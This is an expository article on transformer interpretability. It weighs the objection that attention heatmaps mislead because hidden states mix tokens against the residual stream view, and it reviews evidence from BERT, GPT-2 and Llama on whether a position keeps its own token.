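# The residual stream view and the objection that attention mixes hidden states

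## What does the mixing objection say?

A transformer, the design behind most current large language models, is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors and updates them layer by layer. Through a mechanism called attention, the vector at one place in the text takes in information from the vectors at other places, in proportions between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh for every input. Researchers can print these proportions as a grid with the words of the sentence along both edges, and many people read the grid as a record of which words the model used. The mixing objection holds that this reading is unsafe after the first layer, because by then the vector at a word's place already carries information from other words.

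### The parts of a transformer layer

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A lookup table gives each token a vector, called its embedding, and many models add a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. The model then keeps one vector per position, and each layer updates all of them. The vector at a position after a given layer is the hidden state at that position. The dispute is over how far the hidden state still represents the position's own token, meaning the input token at that position.

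Attention happens in units called heads, several of which run side by side in each layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, defines a head through three kinds of vector. The head multiplies the hidden state at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, glosses the query as standing for the position that needs context, the keys as labels on the other positions, and the values as the information on offer. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at each position $j$, scales it, and passes the results through softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1:

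$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and the output $o_i$ is a weighted average of the values. The full table of weights is the head's attention pattern. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) illustrates one row of such a table for the phrase "This geometric formulation deserves attention". The row has five weights, one for each word, which show how much the position of "deserves" draws on each position, including its own. Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which sets the weights on later positions to zero. BERT, the Google text encoder used in much of the early research, has no such mask.

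Only attention moves information between positions. The MLP, a small nonlinear network, comes after the heads. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) explains that the MLP acts on each position separately and identically, so it can only transform what a position already holds.

The remaining part is the residual connection, which is simply addition. Neither the heads nor the MLP overwrite the vector they work on. The model adds their output to it:

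$$h_i' = h_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O\, o_i, \qquad h_i^{\text{new}} = h_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(h_i'),$$

where each head has its own output matrix $W_O$, and the formula leaves out the normalisation steps that rescale the vectors. Residual connections remain ubiquitous in language models, according to *mHC-SSM* (2026). That paper builds on a newer design, Hyper-Connections, which keeps several parallel vectors per position and learns how to mix them, so the addition there is less plain.

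A text-generating model relies on this mixing because it scores candidates for the next token from the hidden state at the last position. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial, gives the toy case of a context made of "refund", "order" and "please". The last token, "please", is almost no help in predicting the next one, so attention has to bring in information from the other two.

### The argument in steps

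Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. For the input "the key to the cabinets", the right answer is singular because the verb agrees with "key", but the plural noun "cabinets" is distracting.

1. In the first layer, heads compute their queries, keys and values from token embeddings. In every later layer they compute them from hidden states.
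2. Each of those hidden states depends on several input tokens. Softmax never returns an exact zero, so after one layer the hidden state at "cabinets" contains some contribution from every position open to the heads, "key" among them.
3. An attention weight is one number for the whole hidden state. The head multiplies the entire value vector at position $j$ by $A_{ij}$, and the number is the same whether the useful part of that vector came from "cabinets" or from "key".

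A weight on position $j$ is therefore not a weight on token $j$. Suppose a first-layer head copies the subject's singular number from "key" to the position of "cabinets", and a second-layer head at the predicting position then puts a weight of 0.8 on "cabinets". A heatmap labelled with words would show the model relying on the wrong noun, even though the information it used came from "key".

Later heads work on hidden states, and an attention weight scales the whole value vector. These are undisputed facts about the architecture. Hidden states also depend on several tokens, but that dependence could be tiny. If 99 percent of a hidden state's content came from its own token, the word label on the heatmap would mislead hardly anyone. The argument therefore shows that the step from position to token needs support, but only measurement can show whether that step is usually wrong. A head's value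 matrix also typically passes on only part of the hidden state. The attention pattern doesn't show which part, but one can study this using the head's value and output weights (its OV circuit).

### Where the objection came from

Researchers had this suspicion about earlier models before they applied it to transformers. Translation systems before the transformer added attention to a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and carries a running state. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared these systems' attention weights with word alignments from a conventional alignment tool and found a case in which the attention was consistently off by one position. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, suggested a mechanism in which the recurrent network produces hidden states "influenced (potentially) by all words", and the researcher then displays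 the attention weights as if they belonged to the original words.

Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the objection directly in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They deleted hidden states from text classifiers with an attention layer, highest attention weight first, until the classification changed. When a recurrent network had processed the whole text beforehand, they often had to delete a large fraction of the hidden states. The fraction was much smaller when the preceding network let each word see only two neighbours on either side, and it also dropped sharply when there was no preceding network. Apparently the recurrent network had spread the signal of a few informative words over many positions. This is good evidence that mixing can break the link between attention weights and words, although these classifiers were not transformers and had at most two attention layers, one over words and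 one over the resulting sentence vectors.

For transformers, Mareček and Rosa (2019) gave both the warning and the standard reply to it in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*. They examined translation encoders with six layers of sixteen heads each, using heatmaps whose rows and columns were labelled with word pieces. They cautioned that these heatmaps can be misleading, because a head attends to the previous layer's hidden states, which usually mix in other word pieces, and the feed-forward network (the MLP) can then blend or ignore the heads' output. But they also pointed out that residual connections carry the source embedding past the attention mechanism, so each position keeps a significant amount of its own token. In their view, this supports the usual shortcut of treating hidden states as words in context.

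Mareček and Rosa measured neither claim, but they relied on the shortcut to build syntax trees. They treated runs of neighbouring positions that attend to the same place as phrases, then assembled the phrases into trees. These trees agreed with a standard parser's trees better than the best baseline, by 6 to 13 percentage points on a combined score of precision and recall. That would be hard to explain if positions had lost all connection with their tokens. When they picked out the heads that gave the most parser-like trees, 36 percent on average came from the first layer, where no mixing has yet occurred, but another 40 percent came from the last two. They were wary of reading much into that selection, which they had tuned on the parser's output.

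Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, turned the warning into a charge against the literature. They named three practices that take for granted that a hidden state keeps the identity of its token:

- drawing attention weights as links between words, for which they cite twelve papers, the original transformer paper among them;
- summing the attention that a position receives over several layers or heads, although the position may hold a different mixture in each layer;
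- training a classifier on hidden states to detect facts about a word, without asking how much of the word is still there.

The last practice does not involve attention weights, so the objection applies to more than heatmaps. Their own measurements on BERT support it only in part, since they found heavy mixing but could still recover most tokens.

Abnar and Zuidema gave the distinction a vocabulary: "embedding attention" for weights over hidden states and "token attention" for what people would like to know about the input. To see how far apart the two are, they replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" marker, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer moved, and compared that ranking with the attention weights. In the first layer the rank correlation was 0.69. In the second, third and fourth it was 0.10, −0.11 and −0.09, and by the sixth it had climbed back only to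 0.29. The collapse comes just where the objection predicts it. Still, the figures varied a great deal from sentence to sentence, and the weights in the upper layers were close to uniform, which leaves little ranking to correlate with anything. Mixing is a likely cause here but not an isolated one. (Their remedy, attention rollout, multiplies the weights back through the layers.)

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) restate the objection in *LLMs Explain't*. They had hoped to study abstraction through the attention between words such as "Labradoodle" and "dog". They report that researchers commonly assume the vector at a position still corresponds to the word that started there, which they call the "token continuity assumption". In their tests, hidden states had moved well away from their original embeddings by the middle layers, and heatmaps still looked linguistically sensible after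 they shuffled the embeddings. They give no figures for either finding. They also argue that the MLP and the normalisation steps break any linear dependence between one layer's output and the next layer's input. That goes too far, since the residual connection adds the MLP's output to the vector already there.

### Two objections that are easy to confuse with it

Brunner and colleagues use a rank argument to prove that different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. A head's output over a sequence of $n$ positions is the product $AT$, where $A$ is the attention pattern and each row of $T$ is what one position would contribute if it received all the weight. The hidden states pass through a value matrix of width $d_v$ on the way to $T$, so $T$ has at most $d_v$ linearly independent rows. If $n$ is larger than $d_v$, a row of $A$ can change in at least $n - d_v$ independent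 directions without changing $AT$. The changed row must still sum to 1, which removes one direction. Its weights must also not be negative. Softmax makes every original weight strictly positive, so a small enough step along any remaining direction keeps them positive. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so any text of 66 tokens or more has infinitely many attention patterns with identical output.

That proof doesn't depend on mixing. It works equally well in the first layer, where $T$ comes straight from the embeddings, and it guarantees nothing for a text of fifty tokens, however thoroughly the layers have mixed them. The remedy also differs. Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which removes the part of the pattern that doesn't affect the output but still leaves a set of weights on positions. It is also unclear how much the existence of alternative weights matters. Jain and Wallace had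 earlier found some by search. In a negative film review, they could shift the weight from "waste" to "was" with essentially no change in the prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), a reply to them, objects that this treats the weights as independent of the parameters that compute them.

The other complaint is that attention weights correlate poorly with independent measures of importance, such as gradients, which estimate how much the output would move if an input changed slightly. Jain and Wallace used a rank correlation on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Their dataset averages lay between 0.08 and 0.47 with a recurrent encoder, and between 0.48 and 0.84 with an encoder that processes each word separately. Mixing probably accounts for a good part of that difference, but attention can mislead about importance for other reasons, such as when a head puts a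 large weight on a value vector close to zero. Serrano and Smith tested whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states, rather than the original words. They found that, in every model with an encoder, removing hidden states in gradient order changed the classification sooner than removing them in attention order in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. As *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes, most of that debate concerned recurrent classifiers with a single attention mechanism, so its numbers do not carry over directly to transformers.

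### Attention as information flow in 2026

Researchers still use the practice that the objection targets. In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) write that an attention weight "directly quantifies the proportion of information token i retrieves from token j", and they build a training method, FlowTracer, on this reading. For each solution that a model generates, they average the attention weights over all heads in the middle third of the layers, well past the point where heads work on bare embeddings. They treat the averages as capacities in a network of tokens and compute how much of the flow from the question to the answer passes through each token. The 40 percent of tokens with the most flow then get a larger share of the learning signal.

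The method nonetheless raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.4 to 43.4. Dong and colleagues also ran a causal check on school mathematics problems, blocking attention to a fifth of the tokens and letting the model regenerate its solution. The answer changed in 45.9 percent of cases when they blocked high-flow tokens, 29.5 percent when they blocked random ones and 14.9 percent when they blocked low-flow ones. But blocking a position cuts off everything its hidden state holds, whichever token it came from, so the check supports a claim about positions. The high-flow tokens are typically punctuation marks, line breaks and recurring symbols, which Dong and colleagues describe as places where context collects before the model passes it on. A comma's own embedding has little to contribute to a calculation, so most of what later tokens retrieve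 from its position presumably came from other tokens.

Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in search engines. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* studies three models that read a query and a document together and score how well they match. The score comes from the hidden state of a special marker token. Using attribution methods and ablations, the paper found that information about the match generally gathers first at the positions of the query words and reaches the marker only in the last few layers, though the models differed in how they accumulated it. An attention heatmap of those layers would show the marker attending to the query, even though much of the information it receives from those positions is about the document.

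## How does the residual stream view describe the same computation?

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) start from the same mixed hidden states as the mixing objection, but they write each state as a sum, with one term for each part of the model that contributed to it. They call a hidden state written this way the residual stream. This doesn't change what the model computes, and they say most of the algebra was already implicit in earlier work, but it lets researchers examine each term separately.

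The group, at the AI company Anthropic, developed the framework for very small models with at most two attention layers and no MLPs. GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96 layers, each with an MLP. Elhage and colleagues call the lack of MLPs a major weakness, because MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They also left out normalisation and biases (constants that a layer adds). Parts of the framework still apply to full-size models, including the sum.

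### A running sum at every position

After $L$ layers of residual additions, the vector at position $i$ is

$$x_i^{(L)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h} a_i^{(\ell,h)} + m_i^{(\ell)}\Big),$$

where $x_i^{(0)}$ is the token embedding (together with a position vector, in models that add one), $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ at this position, and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is the output of that layer's MLP. As *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) explains, heads and MLPs write straight into the stream when the model normalises the input to each sublayer. BERT normalises the running total itself, so there the earlier terms also change in scale along the way.

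Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, work through the sum for Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers. Each layer adds one vector from its heads and one from its MLP, so the final state at any position is the embedding plus twelve vectors. In the prompt "The man I saw yesterday", the model has to choose between "is" and "are" at the position of "yesterday". Since "yesterday" has no bearing on that choice, Solinsky and Pakhomov expect a head to have copied the singular number of "man" into one of the twelve vectors at that position. Their interpretive tools work on the twelve separate vectors. They consider the running totals, which standard software returns as "hidden states", harder to interpret because these totals combine information from every earlier part of the model.

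The equation has a separate term for each head, although the original transformer paper describes the heads of a layer as a joint operation. In that description the model stacks the heads' result vectors $r^1, r^2, \dots$ into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. Cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and the product becomes a sum:

$$\big[\,W_O^{1}\;\; W_O^{2}\;\cdots\big]\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots\end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1}r^{1} + W_O^{2}r^{2} + \cdots$$

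The heads in a layer run independently, and each adds its own vector to the stream. Programmers prefer the stacked form because one big multiplication runs faster than several small ones. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the additive form for the same reason Elhage and colleagues do, which is that it makes a single head's contribution visible.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

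In this vocabulary a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector there by a matrix, and it "writes" when it adds its output. A head does this in three steps: it computes the values $W_V x_j$, averages them with its attention weights, and multiplies the average by $W_O$. Each weight $A_{ij}$ is a single number, so the output matrix can move inside the sum:

$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j \;=\; \sum_j A_{ij}\,\big(W_O W_V\big)\, x_j .$$

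Elhage and colleagues write this for all positions at once as

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\, x .$$

The tensor product $\otimes$ combines two operations on $x$, a table with a row for each position and a column for each dimension of the stream. The left factor, $A$, mixes rows, which moves content between positions. The right factor, $W_O W_V$, applies the same map to each row. The three steps are $\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_V$, then $A \otimes \mathrm{Id}$, then $\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_O$, where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity, which changes nothing. Composing them multiplies the left factors together and the right factors together, which gives $A \otimes W_O W_V$.

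In these terms, a heatmap prints only $A$ and leaves out $W_O W_V$.

The attention pattern gets the same treatment. Substituting the definitions of the query and the key into their dot product gives

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)^{\top}(W_K x_j) = x_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j ,$$

so that $A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x)$, with the causal mask applied. The usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is missing, but as a constant it can go into $W_Q$.

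Queries, keys and values no longer appear as separate objects, which leaves two matrix products. $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ belongs to the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_O W_V$ belongs to the OV circuit, which determines what the head reads there and what it writes. Running a model this way would be inefficient because the products are much larger than the matrices they come from. The products also have low rank. The models in the paper typically have a stream of 768 dimensions and heads of 64, so $W_O W_V$ is a 768 by 768 matrix that can respond to only 64 independent directions. The attended vector can change along at least 704 others without affecting what the head moves.

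Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that it makes sense to study the two circuits separately. They imagine running the model once, recording every attention pattern, and then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In a model without MLPs, and with normalisation set aside, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens. This is because the only nonlinearity is in computing where each head attends, and the heads move information by matrix multiplication.

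For a head in the first layer, $x$ consists of embeddings, so researchers can write both circuits as tables over the vocabulary. The QK table gives the attention score from any token to any other, and the OV table gives the effect of attending to any token on the prediction of any next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. By the second layer, the first layer has already added to the stream, so these tables no longer cover everything a head responds to. The mixing objection also first applies at the second layer.

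### Virtual weights and persistence

Components write by adding and read by multiplying, so one can calculate the connection between any two of them, however many layers lie between. Suppose an early component writes $W_{\text{out}}u$ and a later one begins by computing $W_{\text{in}}x$. The stream $x$ is a sum that includes $W_{\text{out}}u$, so the result includes $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}u$. Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$ the virtual weights between the two components. If the product is zero, nothing the early component writes reaches the later one directly. A head has three input matrices, so an earlier head can affect its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call this composition.

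The stream also has no privileged basis, meaning that its individual coordinates have no special status. If we apply any rotation $R$ to the space, replacing every stream vector $x$ by $Rx$, every writing matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ by $RW_{\text{out}}$ and every reading matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}$, each component computes $W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}Rx = W_{\text{in}}x$, as before. The model behaves identically, although every number in the stream may have changed, so it makes little sense to ask what the seventeenth number in a hidden state stands for. We have to look instead for subspaces, which are sets of directions that can carry one kind of information and need not line up with the coordinates.

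Since no layer overwrites the stream, whatever a component writes stays there as a term in the sum. It disappears only if a later component writes its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this. They compare the dimensions of the stream to memory, or to bandwidth. They found that in models with a wide stream, the token embeddings occupy a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the dimensions free for later layers.

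Much of the literature calls these vectors embeddings, which suggests that each one represents the token at its position. Elhage and colleagues prefer "residual stream" partly because they believe that the stream "often dedicates subspaces to tokens other than the present token". On this view, hidden states are mixed, and we should expect a position to hold information about other tokens, which the model keeps there for later layers. The view adds to the objection by addressing whether a later head can still read the parts of the mixture separately.

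### The "red car" example

In a simple example, the residual stream has four dimensions. The first two hold the position's own token, and the last two are reserved for the previous token. The code for "red" is (1,0) and the code for "car" is (0,1). In the text "red car", the position of "red" starts with (1,0,0,0) and the position of "car" starts with (0,1,0,0).

A first-layer head attends from each position to the one before it, reads the first two dimensions there and writes them into the last two dimensions here. (Heads that mostly attend to the previous token are common in trained models.) At the position of "car" it adds (0,0,1,0):

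$$(0,1,0,0) + (0,0,1,0) = (0,1,1,0).$$

A second-layer head then puts all its attention on the position of "car". If its value matrix reads the first two dimensions, it gets (0,1) and moves "car". If its value matrix reads the last two, it gets (1,0) and moves "red". The attention pattern is the same, so a heatmap would show a full-strength link to "car" in both cases. That label is wrong in the second case, but the computation is still clear. We can distinguish the two cases from the weights alone, because the virtual weights from the first head's output to the second head's values are zero in the first case and the identity matrix in the second.

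Next, let the first head write into the same two dimensions that hold the own token. The position of "car" becomes

$$(0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1),$$

with nothing in the other two. Reverse the text to "car red", and the position of "red" becomes (1,0) + (0,1), which is also (1,1). Two different texts have left the same vector. Any head or MLP that works from this vector alone must treat them alike, whatever its weights, so it cannot tell which token was the position's own. It can tell only that both words are there. The model might still work out the order from the position before, which holds only the first word of the text, but at this position the order is gone.

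"Mixed" can therefore mean two things. In (0,1,1,0) the tokens are stored side by side, so for each one there is a matrix that returns it and ignores the other. In (1,1) the tokens can't be separated, because different combinations of tokens produce the same vector. The mixing objection as usually stated fits both cases. The embedding of "red" is still a term in the sum that gives (1,1), so the persistence of information in the stream doesn't guarantee that it can be recovered. The running-sum equation for the stream is true of every state, so it cannot by itself show which kind a trained model produces.

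The tidy coordinates are only a convenience. If we rotate the four-dimensional space by 45 degrees in the plane of its second and third dimensions, (0,1,1,0) becomes roughly (0,0,1.41,0). A head whose matrices are rotated with the space still reads "car" or "red" without interference, even though someone inspecting the numbers would see a single active coordinate and might conclude that the position holds one thing.

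In an intermediate case, the first head writes into the shared dimensions at half strength. "Red car" then leaves (0.5, 1) at its last position and "car red" leaves (1, 0.5), so the vectors differ and the larger number marks the last token. But a value matrix can't recover that token cleanly. "Red red" gives (1.5, 0) and "car car" gives (0, 1.5), so a matrix that maps those two correctly to "red" and "car" has to scale everything by two thirds, which turns (0.5, 1) into one third "red" and two thirds "car". An MLP is nonlinear, so it could pick the larger number. In such cases, whether two tokens count as blended depends on which component reads them.

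### Side by side by design, and by training

Some theoretical work builds side-by-side storage into the architecture. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) studies a "disentangled transformer", in which each head appends its output to the end of the vector instead of adding it, so the outputs never overlap. The paper proves that this design is equivalent to an ordinary attention-only transformer, provided the vector may grow with depth. It grows quickly, because each head appends an output as long as the whole existing vector. A layer with twelve heads makes the vector thirteen times as long, and two such layers would take it from 768 numbers to 129,792. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) likens appending to having a very wide ordinary stream, in which all the contributions become almost orthogonal (at right angles, so that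 reading one picks up almost nothing of another).

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, keep the addition and get the separation by assumption. In their attention-only model, every head writes into a subspace orthogonal to those of all the others. They follow one position through two layers with one head each, where each head puts all its weight on a single position. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the heads' output-value products, the token part of the final state is

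$$e_a + W_1 e_b + W_2 e_{a'} + W_2 W_1 e_{b'} .$$

The position's own token is $a$, and the first head copied $b$ from another position. The second head attended to a position whose own token was $a'$. It copied $a'$ along with $b'$, which the first head had already brought to that position. Four position embeddings are carried in the same way, making eight terms. After only two heads, three of the four tokens in the state come from other positions. By the standard of the mixing objection, this state is thoroughly mixed, but a third head could read any one of the eight terms.

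Trained language models have neither guarantee. Their stream has a fixed width, and in the typical model that Elhage and colleagues describe, the twelve heads of a single layer, at 64 dimensions each, could together fill all 768. Solinsky and Pakhomov say that information merges with little loss as long as the added vectors are mostly orthogonal, which is much easier to achieve in hundreds of dimensions than in three. But training has to produce these mostly orthogonal vectors, and Elhage and colleagues stated their remark about subspaces for other tokens as a belief, in a footnote.

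Speech models offer some support for it. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) examined three transformers that process audio in short frames. They describe the same collision as in the (1,1) case. If a frame's vector simply added up the features of neighbouring sounds, a trace of voicing (vibration of the vocal cords, as in "d" but not "t") could come from the current sound or the one before. The researchers averaged the vectors of frames whose current sound is voiced and subtracted the average for unvoiced ones to get a direction for "current sound voiced". They did the same for the previous and next sounds and for other features. In the last layer of WavLM, the model they studied most closely, directions for different relative positions were approximately orthogonal, while directions for related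 features of the same sound were not. In all three models and at every layer, directions were more similar within a relative position than across positions. These comparisons show how the models store the information, but not whether later layers read it separately.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, come closer to an answer for text. They studied GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with MLPs in every layer. Their method is based on the observation that some facts exclude each other. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "under". The method rotates the stream and divides the resulting dimensions into groups, choosing the rotation so that within each group, vectors from different texts lie close to their nearest neighbours. It uses no labels for what any group should represent.

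To interpret a group, they looked for other texts that produced nearly the same values in it. They did this for one occurrence of the token "a", in the stream after layer 4 (counting from zero). The texts that matched in one group all had "a" as the current token. In a second group, they all had "under" as the previous token. In a third, the current token was always at around position 118, and in a fourth, the texts were all about licences and permission. The four groups hold different kinds of information, as in the red-car example, but here in a real model and well past the first layer.

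Huang and Hahn also tested whether the model uses the compartments. They replaced the contents of one group at a time with those from a text that had a different previous token, and measured how much the output changed. If the previous token sits in one subspace, most of the effect should come from one group. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all groups have the same effect and approaches 1 when a single group has all of it. For the previous token at layer 4, the coefficient was 0.89, against 0.36 for a random rotation and 0.66 for the best of the other methods they tried. The average over all five pieces of information they tested, with and without corrections for group size, was 0.71, against 0.56 for the best alternative.

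The method forces the groups to be orthogonal, so their orthogonality is not a finding, but the concentration of the effects is. That concentration varied, and for the name of a sentence's subject at layer 8 the uncorrected score was only 0.50, below the 0.6 that Huang and Hahn regard as satisfactory. They also report that a group's meaning can shift with the input, for instance when a particular pattern occurs in the text, and that they found no clear interpretation for some of the small groups.

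## Does a position keep its own token as layers add to it?

Mareček and Rosa defend word-labelled heatmaps on the grounds that residual connections keep each token's embedding as a term in the running sum. But that term can be too small, or too mixed with the others, to matter. We can ask separately whether the token can be recovered from the hidden state, what share of the state it makes up, and whether later layers still use it. Researchers have good evidence on recovery, some on share, and much less on use.

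### Recovery and share in BERT

In 2019 Brunner and colleagues measured both recovery and share in a 12-layer BERT, using 408 sentence pairs (21,723 tokens) from a corpus of paraphrases. To test recovery, they trained a separate map for each layer to estimate the input vector at a position from the hidden state there. They counted an estimate as a success if the closest input vector from the same text was the correct one. They tested the maps on texts not used in training. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so guessing would succeed about 1.7 percent of the time.

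A linear map recovered 93 percent of input tokens from hidden states at the last layer, and a small nonlinear network did about equally well. Without the map, comparing hidden states directly with input vectors worked well up to layer 4 and then got steadily worse. The token's identity apparently stays available, but not in its original form. A map that worked on layer 1 recovered less than 70 percent of tokens at layers 11 and 12. Neighbouring tokens were much harder to recover than the position's own token, and harder still in later layers.

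The lookup had to choose among only about 58 vectors, which made the test easier than a search through BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. The input vectors also included position embeddings, so a map could sometimes succeed by recovering the position instead of the token. Brunner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3, which suggests that position recovery is not the main explanation for the maps' success.

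To measure share, they used gradients. For each input vector $x_i$ and hidden state $h_j$, they computed how strongly small changes in $x_i$ move $h_j$, and divided by the total over all inputs:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial h_j/\partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_j/\partial x_k \rVert}.$$

This method is called Hidden Token Attribution. The median share contributed by a position's own token, $c_{jj}$, was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. An equal split among 58 tokens would give each 1.7 percent, so even after the last layer the median was about six times an equal share. In the first three layers, the position's own token was always the largest single contributor. Another token contributed more at 18 percent of positions by layer 6, and at 30 percent in the last two layers. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs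 kept a larger share than determiners and prepositions.

At the last layer, another token contributed more than the position's own token at 30 percent of positions, but the linear map failed to recover the position's own token at only 7 percent. So at roughly 23 percent of positions or more, the map recovered the position's own token even though another token contributed more. Brunner and colleagues called this a "seeming contradiction" and suggested that the geometry of the hidden states might explain it.

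### How both results can hold

Storing tokens in separate subspaces would explain how a token can make up a small share of a hidden state and still be recoverable. If a hidden state held ten tokens at equal strength, each in its own subspace, each token's share would be only 10 percent, but a linear map could still recover every one exactly. The current-token group that Huang and Hahn found in GPT-2 Small offers some support for this, since it kept the same role across all the inputs they inspected.

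The BERT data don't establish this explanation, however. The gradient measure records how far each token moves the state, but not in which direction. In the red-car example, "car" would get a share of 50 percent whether the two words occupy separate dimensions or collapse into (1,1). A token's share, however high or low, therefore doesn't show how well the state separates it from other tokens.

The 93 percent success rate doesn't show that the tokens are cleanly separate either, because the lookup step can pick the right token even when the map's output is quite blended. If a linear map returns one third "red" and two thirds "car", the nearest candidate is "car", and the test counts a success. An attention head has no lookup step, so it would copy the mixture. The tokens in BERT may be cleanly separate, or they may be partly blended, with each position's own token still dominant in the directions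 that the map uses. The experiments also examined hidden states without intervening on them, so they can't show that later layers use the token.

### What the model learns to predict

A transformer's residual connections are the same whatever task it is trained on. If they determined how much of a position's own token survives, the training task should make little difference. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) tested this in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, using six-layer models with the same architecture, training data and starting parameters. One model was trained to predict the next token from the preceding ones, as text generators are. Another was trained to fill in masked tokens, as BERT is. A third was the encoder of a translation system.

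One study sorted the hidden states of five million occurrences of common tokens into 10,000 clusters at each layer, then estimated how much a state's cluster reveals about its token. In a next-token model, this information fell steadily from layer to layer. It fell much less in a translation encoder. In a masked-token model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

A second method gave similar results. For each word in a set, the researchers mixed 1,000 occurrences of it with 9,000 of easily confused words (such as "are" and "was" for "is") and checked how many of a state's nearest neighbours came from the same word.

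The differences make sense given the tasks. A translation encoder has to preserve the identity of the source words, whereas a next-token model has to turn the state at each position into a prediction of the next token, and keeping the current token prominent is less useful for that task. This matters for the mixing objection because most current large language models are next-token models, while much of the evidence for persistence comes from BERT.

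It is less clear that the tokens were gone. Clusters and nearest neighbours depend on whatever dominates the whole vector, so a token could drop out of both measures but remain in a small subspace. Voita and colleagues suggest that the masked-token model rebuilds the token from its context in the top layers. The token may instead have been there all along, and the top layers made it prominent again. The 93 percent recovery in BERT favours this second explanation for that model, since a linear map recovered tokens even better from earlier layers than at the end.

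### Token erasure in multi-token words

Stronger evidence of loss comes from words that the tokenizer splits into pieces. Llama-2-7b, a Meta model from 2023, receives "northeastern" as the four tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The last token is unrelated to the word's meaning. Because of the causal mask, the model can assemble the whole word only at that last token.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on hidden states from 428,000 tokens of ordinary text. For every layer, one probe predicted the current token and others predicted its neighbours. The probes chose from the entire vocabulary, which is a stricter test than choosing among 58 candidates.

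On ordinary text, the probes' accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually through the layers. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, it dropped sharply within the early layers. This sharp drop appeared at the ends of names such as "Star Wars" in 5,063 factual prompts and at the ends of 80,606 words from Wikipedia. The drop was much milder at the first and middle tokens of a name, so it is unlikely that the probes were simply less accurate on the kinds of tokens that occur in names. Llama-3-8b showed the same pattern.

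Feucht and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of a process that replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs that this process begins in the first attention layer of GPT-2. They split the attention score between two tokens into parts that depend on the tokens themselves and parts that depend on their positions. The position-dependent parts favour nearby tokens. In some heads, the token-dependent part is large for pieces of the same word. For example, in two of the heads, "sap" is the preceding token with the highest score for "iens", as in "sapiens".

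If erasure marks assembled words, scanning a text for erasure should find them. Feucht and colleagues tested this with a score based on the drop in probe accuracy between layers 1 and 9. For Llama-2-7b, they used it to extract about 1,800 sequences from Wikipedia articles. Of these, 44.9 percent were multi-token words or names, but the method found less than 2 percent of all such words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5 percent of the extracted sequences were multi-token words or names. They suggest that this model, whose vocabulary is four times as large, assembles longer phrases instead. The evidence for erasure itself looks strong in both models, but the score detects words poorly.

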